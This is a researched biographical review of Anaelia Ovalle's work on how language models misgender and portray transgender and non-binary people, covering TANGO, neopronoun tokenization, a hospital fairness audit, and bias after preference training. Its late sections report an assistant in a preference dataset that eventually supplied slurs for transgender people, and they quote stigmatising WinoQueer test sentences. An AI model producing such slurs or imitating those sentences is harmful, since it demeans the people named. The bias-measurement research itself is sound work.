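# Anaelia Ovalle: career and research on how language models treat transgender and queer people

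## Education, early jobs and the move into fairness research

Anaelia Ovalle (they/them) is a computer scientist who studies how language models treat transgender and non-binary people, abbreviated as TGNB in their papers. They received a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2024, then joined Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a research laboratory at Meta. Most earlier research on gender bias in language software compared men with women. Ovalle studies how the same software affects people whom that comparison leaves out. During an Amazon internship, they built TANGO, a dataset that other researchers can use to test for these effects. According to the biography printed with *Excellence in STEM with Anaelia Ovalle* (2023), an interview by the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, Ovalle is Afro-Caribbean, queer and non-binary, and works on whom AI language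 technology serves best and whom it may leave out.

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model learns even grammar from patterns in its training text, and it tends to do badly with whatever that text seldom contains. Fairness researchers study whether such systems work equally well for different groups of people and portray them without contempt. They call it an allocational harm when a system causes someone to lose a job interview or a visa, and a representational harm when the portrayal itself is harmful.

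Misgendering belongs mostly to the second kind. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), which Ovalle co-wrote, defines it as addressing someone, by accident or on purpose, with a gendered term that does not match their gender identity. For example, a model misgenders someone when it calls them "he" just after the user has introduced them as "they". Neopronouns are newer gender-neutral pronouns such as xe/xem or ze/hir. Pronouns are not a reliable guide to gender, since some non-binary people use "he" or "she" and others use several sets.

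### From mobile games to Meta

Ovalle graduated in data science from the University of San Francisco in May 2017. That summer they interned at Unity Technologies, which makes software for video games, and built models of player engagement to help developers keep their players. They worked there as a data scientist on the monetization team from September 2017 to August 2019. In an older CV, Ovalle describes personalising advertisements and recommending in-app purchases, partly with reinforcement learning (programs that learn from trial and reward), and reports that this work improved ad spend by more than 5 per cent.

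In September 2019 Ovalle started at UCLA under Kai-Wei Chang, who specialises in language processing. They received a four-year Eugene V. Cota-Robles fellowship, a GEM fellowship in 2020 and a National Science Foundation traineeship in 2021, the year they received their master's degree. According to their home page, they also co-chaired the university's organisation for graduate women in computer science.

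Ovalle worked in industry every summer from 2020 to 2023. At Amazon Prime Video in 2020, their job was to find racist content in the catalogue so that the company could flag it for viewers. On Meta's Responsible AI team in 2021, they built a measure of whether the ranking of Instagram Reels, the app's short videos, drew fairly on different sources of content while staying relevant to users. Facebook's advertising team later adopted the method, according to a more recent CV of Ovalle's. They spent the summers of 2022 and 2023 with Amazon's Trustworthy Alexa group, where their work led to TANGO and a study of how models split pronouns into pieces. They began their work on preference training during an internship at FAIR in the autumn of 2023.

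Ovalle probably received their doctorate in December 2024, the date given in their more recent CV, which is online as a copy on a site that is not theirs. The older CV, which was still on their own website in May 2025, lists them as a "PhD Candidate" with an end date of August 2024. But the publication list in the dissertation includes a workshop paper dated 6 November 2024, which an August filing could hardly have contained. The IEEE Computer Society called Ovalle "Dr." in July 2023, but the biography on the same page describes them as a Ph.D. candidate, and Ovalle mentions in the interview that they still have a dissertation to write.

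Ovalle dates the research scientist post at FAIR from December 2024, and Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, a December 2025 paper on reasoning in several languages, confirm it with a FAIR affiliation. The papers of 2026 disagree:

- In January, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, list Ovalle as independent.
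- In March, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, most of them at FAIR, list Ovalle under UCLA.
- Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, list Ovalle under FAIR, in a paper that first appeared in March and has a version dated 23 October.

Authors often list the affiliation they had when they did the work, so the October date does not prove that Ovalle was at Meta in October. The job there may have ended around the turn of the year. The papers' affiliations last match in December 2025.

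### The dissertation and its influences

Ovalle (2024) asks two research questions in the dissertation *Learning from the Outliers*. The first, a technical question, is what stops large language models from representing transgender and nonbinary people fairly, and how developers could build models that serve them better. The second is what gaps in the usual AI fairness frameworks allow marginalised groups to be overlooked, and how researchers should revise those frameworks. Chang chaired the committee, with Wei Wang, Yizhou Sun and Keith C. Norris as members.

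Part of Ovalle's early research at UCLA concerned health and race. In 2021 they co-wrote a paper, with Chandra Ford as first author, on whether existing public health surveillance could monitor racism, stigma and the unequal burden of COVID-19. Most chapters of Ovalle's book deal with gender, but the last study is about hospital patients. In the acknowledgements, Ovalle thanks Ford, Bita Amani and Lisa Bowleg as examples of critical scholarship, and Ellesse Akre and Paris Adkins-Jackson for "opening my eyes to everything beyond a p-value". They also thank Majid Sarrafzadeh, who co-wrote the hospital study, for his support, and name Sunipa Dev, Remi Denton and Zeerak Talat as mentors.

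In August 2022 Ovalle attended a summer course at Bowleg's Intersectionality Training Institute. Intersectionality, which comes from Black feminist thought, is the analysis of how systems of power such as racism and sexism combine. Ovalle told the IEEE Computer Society that the training was "a game-changer" and gave them a new vocabulary for analysing how harm to underserved groups persists. The course did not start Ovalle's interest in non-binary gender, since their first paper on the subject came a year earlier, but it preceded the publication of the hospital study and their later writing on intersectionality.

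### SLOGAN: unequal errors among similar patients

*Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN* (Ovalle, Dev and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of ordinary fairness checks, which usually measure global bias. This is the difference in a model's accuracy between whole groups, such as all patients with diabetes and all patients without. These averages can hide a part of the hospital population for which the model performs far worse. Local bias is the same difference in accuracy measured within a cluster of similar patients.

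The tool that looks for such clusters, SLOGAN, extends an earlier one called LOGAN, which Jieyu Zhao and Chang published in 2020. Both build on K-means, a standard procedure that sorts data points into clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its own. SLOGAN chooses the clusters $C$ that minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\min_C \; L_c + \lambda L_b + \gamma L_s$$

$L_c$ is the ordinary K-means term, which keeps similar patients together. $L_b$ is the gap in the model's accuracy between the two groups within each cluster. Its weight $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so minimising the sum favours clusters with large gaps. The new term, $L_s$, is based on the squared difference between the two groups' total SOFA scores (a hospital measure of organ failure) in each cluster. With $\gamma$ zero or positive, this discourages clusters that compare very sick patients in one group with mildly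 ill patients in the other. Because the formula uses totals and not averages, it also penalises a cluster for having more patients from one group than from the other, which makes it a somewhat blunt way to match severity.

The audited model was a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The patient records came from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified database. A version of the language model BERT adapted to clinical text turned each patient's notes into numbers that the procedure could cluster. A cluster counted as biased if accuracy differed between the groups by at least 10 percentage points and their SOFA scores differed by no more than 0.8. Across 12 patient attributes, including sex, ethnicity and insurance type, the average accuracy gap in biased clusters was 34.2 points for SLOGAN, 21.5 for LOGAN and 12.5 for plain K-means.

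Chapter 8 of the dissertation uses diabetes as its main example. The figures are the model's accuracy in per cent, first for all patients and then for the cluster where each method found its largest gap.

| | Patients with diabetes | Patients without diabetes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 75.0 | 84.1 | 9.1 |
| K-means cluster | 55.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
| LOGAN cluster | 60.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 |
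| SLOGAN cluster | 54.5 | 91.7 | 37.1 |

In the worst cluster, the model was right about barely more than half of the patients with diabetes, but an auditor who looked only at the overall figures would have seen a gap of 9 points. In that cluster, 62.5 per cent of patients had chronic illnesses other than diabetes, the largest share of any cluster. Its notes typically included words such as "sputum" and "acinetobacter", a bacterium, which fits the serious infections that can accompany severe diabetes. Ovalle and colleagues interpreted this as consistent with the medical literature on health disparities.

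The exact size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The test set had only 309 patients, and the two flagged clusters together held 15.4 per cent of the cases, or about 48 people, so a few different predictions would change the percentages considerably. The procedure also searches for large gaps by design, and Ovalle and colleagues chose the values of the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ that produced the largest ones, so a high number is partly a product of the search. They derived their thresholds from 1,000 random resamplings of the data, which offers some protection against chance, and they call for repeating the experiment on other groups of patients. They also warn that a clean result from the tool does not prove that a model is safe.

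### Non-binary people in surveys, word counts and embeddings

The work on gender had begun earlier, with the 2021 paper that Dev led and on which Ovalle was one of three equal contributors. Dev and colleagues first surveyed non-binary people with some knowledge of AI, recruiting them through social media and mailing lists. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and 19 people responded. Sixteen used they/them pronouns and one used xe/xem. All but two were white, none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and most lived in the United States.

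The respondents tried demonstrations of three kinds of language software and described what could go wrong for non-binary people. For each kind, more than 84 per cent could think of a bad outcome, and misgendering came up for all three.

- Named entity recognition picks out the names of people and places in a text. A résumé scanner that relies on it might reject an applicant because it does not recognise an unusual chosen name as a name.
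- Coreference resolution works out which words refer to the same person. It may link "they" to a football team when the writer meant one of the players, or fail to recognise "xe" as a pronoun at all.
- Machine translation drew the most serious concern. One example was *kathoey*, an accepted word for trans people in Thailand, which came out in English as the derogatory "ladyboy".

Respondents also worried about insurance software that refuses a claim because a diagnosis does not match the recorded gender, and about grading software that marks singular "they" as an error. These answers show which harms informed people can foresee, but not how often the harms occur, and 19 mostly white respondents with a background in AI cannot represent non-binary people in general. Dev and colleagues acknowledge this and present the survey mainly as a trial of its design.

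The other half of the paper, which chapter 4 of the dissertation expands, looks for the causes in the text that models learn from. In a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2021, with 4.5 billion words and other units of text, "he" occurs more than 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million and "they" 4.9 million. "Xe" occurs about 4,500 times, "ze" 7,400 and "ey" 2,900. Even these small counts overstate the use of neopronouns, because "Xe" is mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" mostly a Polish word. The count for "they" is misleading too, because only one of the 150 random uses that Ovalle and co-authors checked by hand referred to a single non-binary person.

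This scarcity carries over into word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and place words used in similar contexts close together. In GloVe, a widely used embedding method, the nearest neighbours of "he" included "his" and "man", while those of "xe" were fragments such as "gtx" and "tl". Cosine similarity measures how close two words are on a scale from −1 to 1. "Doctor" scored 0.809 with "man" and 0.791 with "woman", but −0.062 with "transman" and 0.037 with "nonbinary". The classic test of gender bias, which checks whether a profession is closer to men or women, therefore has almost nothing to measure for these words.

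The sentiment results were clearer. A standard association test compares how close two sets of words lie to pleasant terms such as "joy" and unpleasant ones such as "agony", with zero meaning no difference. The score was 0.916 in favour of words for men and women over words for non-binary and trans people, compared with −0.02 for random points. With pronouns alone, it fell to 0.2. These associations are weaker evidence than the word counts, because a rare word's position is unstable and a few odd sentences can determine its neighbours. Dev and colleagues point to "fasiq", an Arabic word for a person of corrupt character, as a derogatory neighbour of "genderfluid". The longer list in the dissertation also includes "supercouple" and "montserratian", which look more like noise than prejudice.

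The last experiment tested misgendering directly, using BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Dev and colleagues gave it sentence pairs such as "Alex went to the hospital for *their* appointment. ___ was feeling sick", using 919 gender-neutral names. The possessive in the first sentence shows which pronoun belongs in the gap. BERT chose correctly in 86.1 per cent of cases for "he", 78.5 per cent for "she" and 52.1 per cent for "they", but never for "xe" or "ze". Dev and colleagues attributed this failure to the absence of both words from BERT's vocabulary, which left the model no single unit to put in the gap. The 2021 paper did not establish how much of the trouble with neopronouns comes from their rarity in the training text and how much from the way a model splits unfamiliar words into pieces.

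## Measuring misgendering and tracing one of its causes

The 2021 test gave BERT a sentence with one gap to fill, but people mostly use language models to write whole passages. Two studies that grew out of Ovalle's summers at Amazon examined models that write such passages. The first measured how often the models misgender people, and the second looked for a cause in how they split words.

### TANGO: from a wiki sentence to a score

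In *I'm fully who I am* (2023), Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues started from earlier surveys in which TGNB people recorded daily sources of stress. Two of these, misgendering and hostile reactions to someone disclosing their gender, can occur in written text. Their dataset, TANGO, has a set of prompts for each.

For the misgendering prompts, Ovalle and colleagues took random sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a website that volunteers write about non-binary people and topics. They kept sentences that open with a person and later refer back to that person with a pronoun, then made both replaceable. The person became either a name (typically masculine, typically feminine or neutral) or a description of someone less familiar, such as "the cellist in my orchestra". The pronoun became he, she, they, xe, ey or fae. This produced 2,880 prompts, 480 for each set of pronouns. (One table caption in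 the paper gives 2,400, but the rows of the table add up to 2,880.)

A later study of such tests, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, includes an example that can be followed from start to finish:

1. The template describes a person as an American actor known for roles in film, with blanks for the person and the pronouns.
2. "Jaime" and "they" fill the blanks: "Jaime is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film."
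3. A small Llama model continues the text: "In 2017, she played the role of the main character".
4. The scoring program compares the first pronoun in the continuation, "she", with the "they" of the prompt. They differ, so the continuation counts as misgendering.

Pronoun consistency is the share of continuations whose first pronoun matches the one in the prompt. Ovalle and colleagues chose this simple rule because coreference software, though more sophisticated, itself has trouble with "they" and neopronouns. Each prompt mentions only one person, so the first pronoun in the continuation usually refers to that person.

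To check the program, they had crowdworkers judge 1,200 continuations, with three workers judging each one. Many workers did not know neopronouns and mislabelled 45 per cent of them in a trial round. After a short lesson, the error rate fell to 17 per cent. The program agreed with the workers' majority verdict in 85 per cent of cases for GPT-2, 89 per cent for GPT-Neo and 95 per cent for OPT. The table shows the percentage of continuations that the workers judged to have the right pronoun. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough guide to its size.

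| Model | Parameters | He or she | Singular they | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 81.8 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 83.9 | 36.5 | 16.6 |
| OPT | 350 million | 93.7 | 46.7 | 60.8 |

Crowdworker errors could shift these figures by some points but cannot explain the gap between 82 and 10 per cent. OPT's 60.8 is less impressive than it looks, since the model often just repeated the prompt, and the workers rated its text as much less coherent than that of the other two models. An early version of ChatGPT did far better, with 96 per cent for "he" and "she", 95 for "they" and 74 for neopronouns.

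After a prompt with "xe", the three older models mostly switched to "he". They were more likely to misgender people who use singular "they" when the prompt gave a name than when it gave a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra". One model used "they" correctly 67 per cent of the time after a description, but only 22 per cent after a name. Linguists have found the same preference in human readers, who accept singular "they" more easily for someone unfamiliar.

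The models also put "the" or "a" before "fae" in 43 per cent of the cases where it was the subject, as if it were a noun. "Fae" is also a word for fairies, so this example proves little about other neopronouns, but it suggested a problem with grammar that the second study examined.

### How models respond to gender disclosure

TANGO's other part contains gender disclosures, which are statements of a person's gender identity such as "Alex is genderfluid". Ovalle and colleagues combined 52 identities, 18 ways of stating them and 1,520 names into 1,422,720 prompts. They had each of the three older models continue 19,800 of these, in the form "[name] is [identity] and". They then scored each continuation, without its prompt, using Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is from 0 to 1. They counted continuations that scored above 0.5 as toxic.

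By that standard, 6 per cent of the continuations about TGNB identities were toxic, against 2 per cent for men and women. The rate varied widely by identity. It was 16 per cent for "genderfluid", 11 for "genderqueer" and 9 for "gender nonconforming", but 3 for "transgender" and for "nonbinary", less than the 4 per cent for "woman". "Man" had the lowest rate, 0.5 per cent. Almost 99 per cent of the references to genitals came after TGNB identities. Seven of the nine identities compared were TGNB, so an even spread would also have put most of these references there, but not 99 per cent.

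Toxicity scores for TGNB identities were significantly lower with 16 of 17 alternative phrasings, such as "came out as genderfluid", than with a plain "is". They remained higher than the scores for men and women with all 17.

The weak point of this measurement is the classifier, Perspective. One continuation it flagged as toxic does little more than repeat that a genderqueer person is a lesbian. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on queer people and language software, cites several papers in which classifiers treated words like "gay" and "queer" as toxic even in neutral or positive sentences. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from Perspective rather than the models. Ovalle and colleagues had transgender authors on their team read 20 flagged continuations about transgender people, and these authors agreed with 19 of the flags. That is reassuring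 for text about transgender people, but the check did not cover the identities with the highest rates of flagged text.

### Why a model splits "xem" but not "her"

Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, took up the question that the 2021 paper had left open. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units, or tokens. Many models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its list of tokens from a large sample of text:

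1. It splits every word into single characters.
2. It finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often and joins them into a new unit.
3. It repeats the second step until the list reaches a set size, about 50,000 tokens in the models tested here.

"Her" is so common that the procedure joins "h" and "e" and then adds the "r", making the word a single token. In "xem" it joins "e" and "m" because many words contain "em", but "x" comes before "em" too rarely for another join, so the word ends up as two tokens, "x" and "em".

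Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. Each set of pronouns has five forms, for example he, him, his, his and himself, or xe, xem, xir, xirs and xirself. Counting the tokens in each form gives

$$\text{he: } \frac{1+1+1+1+2}{5} = 1.2 \qquad\qquad \text{xe: } \frac{1+2+2+2+3}{5} = 2.0$$

The average over nine sets of neopronouns was 1.87.

Splitting matters because a model stores one embedding per token. Training can shape the embedding of "her" to fit its role as a pronoun, but "xem" is split into "x" and "em", whose embeddings are shared with every other word that contains those tokens. Earlier research had linked heavy splitting to mistakes in recognising parts of speech, and Ovalle and colleagues suspected that it also kept models from learning that "xem" is a pronoun.

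They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The test sentences came mainly from MISGENDERED, a dataset by Tamanna Hossain and colleagues whose sentences state a person's pronouns and then leave a blank for one. Whichever matching form of he, she or xe the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Two other scores measured grammar, one through case errors (the wrong form of a pronoun, as in "hers went to the store") and the other through injection errors (a preference for "the xe" over "xe").

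The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose correctly in 96.8 per cent of cases for "he", 71.6 per cent for "she" and 0.7 per cent for "xe". Its rate of injection errors was 85 per cent for "xe", compared with 24 per cent for "he" and 17 per cent for "she". The model with 1.4 billion parameters did no better on "xe", scoring 0.3 per cent. Across the tests, pronoun accuracy fell as grammatical errors rose, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.63. This fits the theory, but anything that makes "xe" difficult for a model would produce both kinds of error, so the correlations do not show that one causes the other.

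### Two remedies

The stronger evidence comes from trying to repair the models. Ovalle and colleagues trained them further on up to 462,345 Wikipedia biographies, after replacing "he" and "she" with "xe" in 10 to 50 per cent of the texts. They then added two changes, separately and together.

Pronoun tokenization parity adds forms such as "xem" to the tokenizer's list as whole tokens. Each gets its own embedding, which starts with random values and is adjusted during training. The other change retrains only the lexical layer, which holds the model's embeddings, and leaves everything else fixed. The reasoning is that the model has already learned how English pronouns behave and only has to learn some new ones. Retraining this layer alone also cut training time by 17 to 22 per cent.

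The table shows the percentage of times the smallest model chose the right form of "xe" with the smallest and the largest share of altered biographies.

| Further training | 10% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole model, original tokens | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Whole model, tokenization parity | 37.8 | 26.7 |
| Lexical layer only, original tokens | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Lexical layer only, tokenization parity | 53.6 | 58.4 |

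The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 14.1 to 58.4 per cent. These figures come from the 50 per cent column and compare ordinary further training with both remedies together. Even with both remedies, the model got about four in ten cases wrong. Accuracy also fell from 96.8 to 77.5 per cent on "he" and from 71.6 to 58.2 per cent on "she". Ovalle and colleagues consider some loss acceptable when it helps the group that the model serves worst, but they leave it to the people affected to decide the balance.

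The best training method also depended on model size. With 10 per cent of the biographies altered, the model with 410 million parameters reached 56.2 per cent when parity was combined with retraining the whole model, and 40.6 per cent when it was combined with retraining the lexical layer alone. For the largest model, the figures were 45.0 and 36.3 per cent.

### Tokenization or plain rarity?

The two causes are hard to separate, since BPE splits neopronouns because they are rare. But the experiment holds rarity steady within each column of the table, where the models trained on the same texts with the same number of neopronouns. In the 10 per cent column, whole tokens more than doubled accuracy. Within the range tested, five times as many altered biographies did not improve the accuracy of the model that kept its original tokens.

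Other results in the same paper show that splitting is not the whole explanation. The original tokenizer kept "xe" whole and split only the other forms, yet the untrained model with 160 million parameters scored zero on the whole set, so it never chose even "xe". That failure must have another cause, and the word's rarity can explain it.

It is also uncertain why parity works. The new token keeps the pronoun whole, but it also starts without whatever the model had learned about "x" and "em" from other words. Splitting "her" into pieces would help to separate these effects, but the paper includes no such experiment. Another possible test is the set ve, ver, vis, which by the paper's count has a fertility of 1.2, the same as "he". If models did as badly with "ve" as with "xe", splitting would be unlikely to be the main problem. Ovalle and colleagues trained and tested only "xe", and acknowledge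 that other neopronouns may behave differently. They make a good case that tokenization contributes to misgendering, but they do not show how much.

### Newer models, and scores that disagree

GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT are now outdated, and their error rates are weak evidence of how current products perform. Later studies have repeated the tests on newer models, and the results depend heavily on the task.

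*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an extended version of MISGENDERED. GPT-4o filled the gap correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases for each of eight neopronouns, and Claude 4 Sonnet in at least 92 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 1 and 70 per cent, but it also scored only 21 per cent on "he", which suggests it had trouble with the task itself rather than with neopronouns in particular. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored above 72 per cent on all eight.

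Models scored lower when they wrote freely. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) adapted TANGO's prompts to 11 sets of pronouns and tested 22 models. Average accuracy was 75 per cent for Claude 4 and 73 for GPT-4o, compared with 22 for GPT-2. Gemini 1.5 Pro did poorly partly because almost half its continuations had no pronoun, which is not the same as misgendering. None of the models produced a neopronoun when the prompt did not specify a gender.

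In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a more everyday task, rewriting 640 short texts as journalism or as comedy. The models misgendered fewer than 5 per cent of people whom the original called "he" or "she". If the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she" in line with gender stereotypes. In one case GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a Mrs. Thompson but left "they" unchanged inside a quotation. The study did not test neopronouns. The newest model in these three studies, Claude 4 Sonnet, came out in May 2025, so the studies do not cover the systems of late 2026.

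GPT-4o scores at least 95 per cent on neopronouns in one test and 73 per cent on average in another. Subramonian, who had worked with Ovalle on the 2021 paper, and colleagues investigated this kind of conflict by comparing the two main ways to measure misgendering. One checks which pronoun a model assigns the highest probability in a gap, as MISGENDERED does, and the other checks which pronoun it writes in free text, as TANGO does. They converted each dataset so that both methods could score it, and tested six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families.

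The two methods gave opposite results in 20.2 per cent of cases, and in 24.2 per cent for "xe". Agreement was moderate on TANGO, between 0.40 and 0.76, and close to zero on MISGENDERED, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. TANGO had an advantage because its gap version came from sentences the model had just written, while MISGENDERED used ready-made sentences that a model would seldom produce.

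This matters for the tokenization study, which measured success by how well models filled gaps in MISGENDERED sentences. Ovalle and colleagues justified that score with the earlier finding that TANGO's program agreed with human judges, but those judges had read free text. The rise to 58.4 per cent is therefore good evidence about which word a model picks to fill a gap. It is still unknown how much less often the repaired models would misgender someone in a story or a biography.

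TANGO's first-pronoun rule also has problems. Two researchers on a team led by Subramonian read 2,400 continuations, based on MISGENDERED and a third dataset, and compared their judgments with the rule's results. The rule missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text, and it sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to somebody else. It also cannot detect misgendering without pronouns. For example, some models wrote that Elizabeth "is a girl" right after a sentence that gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him. Other continuations used no pronouns at all, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model produced these especially often for "xe". Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing a test that resembles the model's intended use, such as a dialogue test for a chatbot.

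### Reception

Ovalle's two papers are about pronouns, which have become the largest topic in research on queer people and language technology. Weber and colleagues reviewed 86 papers in the field, and about 30 per cent dealt with pronouns. They discuss TANGO as an example of template-based testing, the most common way to look for bias in language models. They say templates can expose glaring bias but do not represent how people actually use language. This criticism applies only partly to TANGO, which substitutes names and pronouns into sentences from a community-written wiki.

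They also criticise the field for pointing out bias more often than reducing it, and note that developers rarely adopt the fixes researchers propose. *Tokenization Matters* does offer a fix, but it is for models that have already learned to split neopronouns. Few of the reviewed papers involved queer people in developing or evaluating the methods. TANGO had a trans non-binary lead author and drew on community sources, but crowdworkers of unknown gender judged the pronouns. The survey's authors belong to Queer in AI, which Ovalle helps to run, so theirs is not entirely an outside view.

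More than three quarters of the surveyed papers deal with English, as do both of Ovalle's. *GRUFF* (2026), which cites both, examines whether models keep to the right pronouns in German.

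## Research at Meta on preference training and multilingual reasoning

Most of the models that Ovalle tested at Amazon had only learned to continue text. Developers train a chatbot further, on example answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better, partly to prevent harmful ones. During their 2023 internship at FAIR, Ovalle began examining whether this extra training removes bias against TGNB people. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) found that it often does not. In three of the four models they followed through the usual stages of training, text about TGNB people became less favourable relative to text about men and women. Chang was a co-author, as were Adina Williams and Levent Sagun of FAIR, who also worked on Ovalle's later study of reasoning.

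### How preference training works

The usual sequence has three stages:

1. Pretraining on a very large collection of text produces the base model.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses to instructions.
3. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have marked the one they prefer.

One method for the third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no second model of that kind. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and uses a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model, to limit how far the new model drifts. The reward is implicit in the two models' probabilities:

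$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The full formula has another term, but it is the same for both responses and cancels when they are compared. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The models Ovalle studied used $\beta = 0.1$.

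Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 2 per cent and response B 3 per cent, and training changes these to 4 and 1.5 per cent. A's probability has doubled, so its reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. B's has halved, so its reward is about −0.07. DPO converts the difference of 0.14 into a 53 per cent chance that a person would prefer A. If people did choose A, further training raises that chance. Because the reward depends on how much a probability has changed, even an improbable response can have a high reward.

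### What developers tested for

Ovalle and colleagues read the public documentation of the 15 leading model families on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Developers of nine families reported red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, but they used different methods and some disclosed more than others. Three families had no documented test for bias.

Only five, including three versions of Claude, had results from a public benchmark that includes any TGNB identity. Among such benchmarks, BBQ covers transgender men and women, and Discrim-Eval covers "non-binary". The older tests Winogender and WinoBias compare only men and women. Only Claude's documentation described a bias check on preference data. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish.

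### Negative regard before and after training

The experiment covered 16 models from a public collection by the company Contextual AI. There were two sizes each of Pythia and Llama, and each size came in four versions: the base model, the model after SFT, after DPO alone, and after SFT and then DPO. The preference data came from three English datasets meant to make models helpful and harmless.

Ovalle and colleagues combined 100 names, 50 identities and 18 forms of gender disclosure from TANGO into 90,000 prompts, and generated five continuations of each. They then used a classifier that Chang had helped develop to label each continuation as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person. The table shows the percentage of negative continuations for TGNB identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

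| Model | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

Llama 13B started with the smallest gap, 3.86 points, and ended with 13.06. Pythia 2.8B ended with the same gap it started with. DPO alone clearly reduced the gap in both Pythia models but more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Ovalle and colleagues report a significant fall in three of the four models, but their table does not support this for Llama 7B. Its gap went from 7.02 to 6.84, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 5.86 to 8.29 and 5.95 to 7.88, so there is no detectable change.

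They conclude that the result of DPO depends heavily on the model it starts from. The table supports this well, since all four models ended with a larger gap when SFT came first. Preference training was not always the stage that widened the gap. In Llama 13B, SFT accounts for 8.4 of the 9.2 points, and the small rise after it is within the margin of error. In Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, DPO added to the gap left by SFT.

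The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of words. Four of the 50 identities are binary ("man", "woman", "boy" and "girl"), and the other 46 include "neuter", "half and half" and "in-between". A strange continuation of "Sam is neuter" may have more to do with the word than with attitudes to non-binary people. But the choice of words cannot explain why the gap grew, because the words were the same at every stage.

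To see what had changed, Ovalle and colleagues read continuations that had gone from neutral to strongly negative. The base version of Llama 13B described a bigender person's transition as slow but important. After DPO, the model continued the same prompt by describing a person who "is living a lie" and fears being fired. The most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. The researchers chose these texts because the scores had jumped by at least 75 points, so the examples illustrate the worst changes but don't show how often they happen. A sympathetic story about a trans person who loses a job can also count as negative regard.

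That ambiguity may also explain why continuations were more often negative after phrases like "came out as genderfluid" than after a plain "is genderfluid", even though most such phrases had lowered the toxicity score in the 2023 study. A story about coming out can include rejection without containing insults.

### A possible cause in the training data

A search of the three preference datasets for a few terms such as "transgender" and "non-binary" found 1,043 examples in one from Reddit, 250 in a second and 12 in the third. The Reddit examples included arguments about transgender athletes. In the second dataset, one user asked for insults for transgender people, and the assistant eventually supplied a list of slurs.

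Ovalle and colleagues suggest that such material might do more harm in SFT because SFT uses only the preferred response in each pair, so the model learns to imitate that response even when it was merely the less bad of the two. DPO uses both responses, so a model can learn what made one better than the other. The explanation would fit the large jump in Llama 13B after SFT, but they did not test it by, for example, removing these examples and training again.

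### Looking for bias in the reward

The last experiment used the implicit reward itself. WinoQueer, a dataset by Virginia Felkner and colleagues, contains stigmatising statements collected with the help of LGBTQ+ people. Ovalle and colleagues took 15,600 sentence pairs from it that differ only in the group they name, such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and the same sentence about cisgender people (those who are not transgender). They counted how often the sentence about the TGNB group had the higher implicit reward. With no bias, this should happen in about 50 per cent of pairs.

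| Model | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.70 | 50.74 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.58 | 61.00 |
| Llama 7B | 83.45 | 77.65 |
| Llama 13B | 74.40 | 91.53 |

Seven of the eight figures are significantly above 50, which means that DPO had shifted those models' probabilities in favour of the insult to TGNB people over the same insult to cisgender people. The terms for the TGNB group here included "LGBTQ" and "queer", which also cover sexual orientation, so the result is not only about gender.

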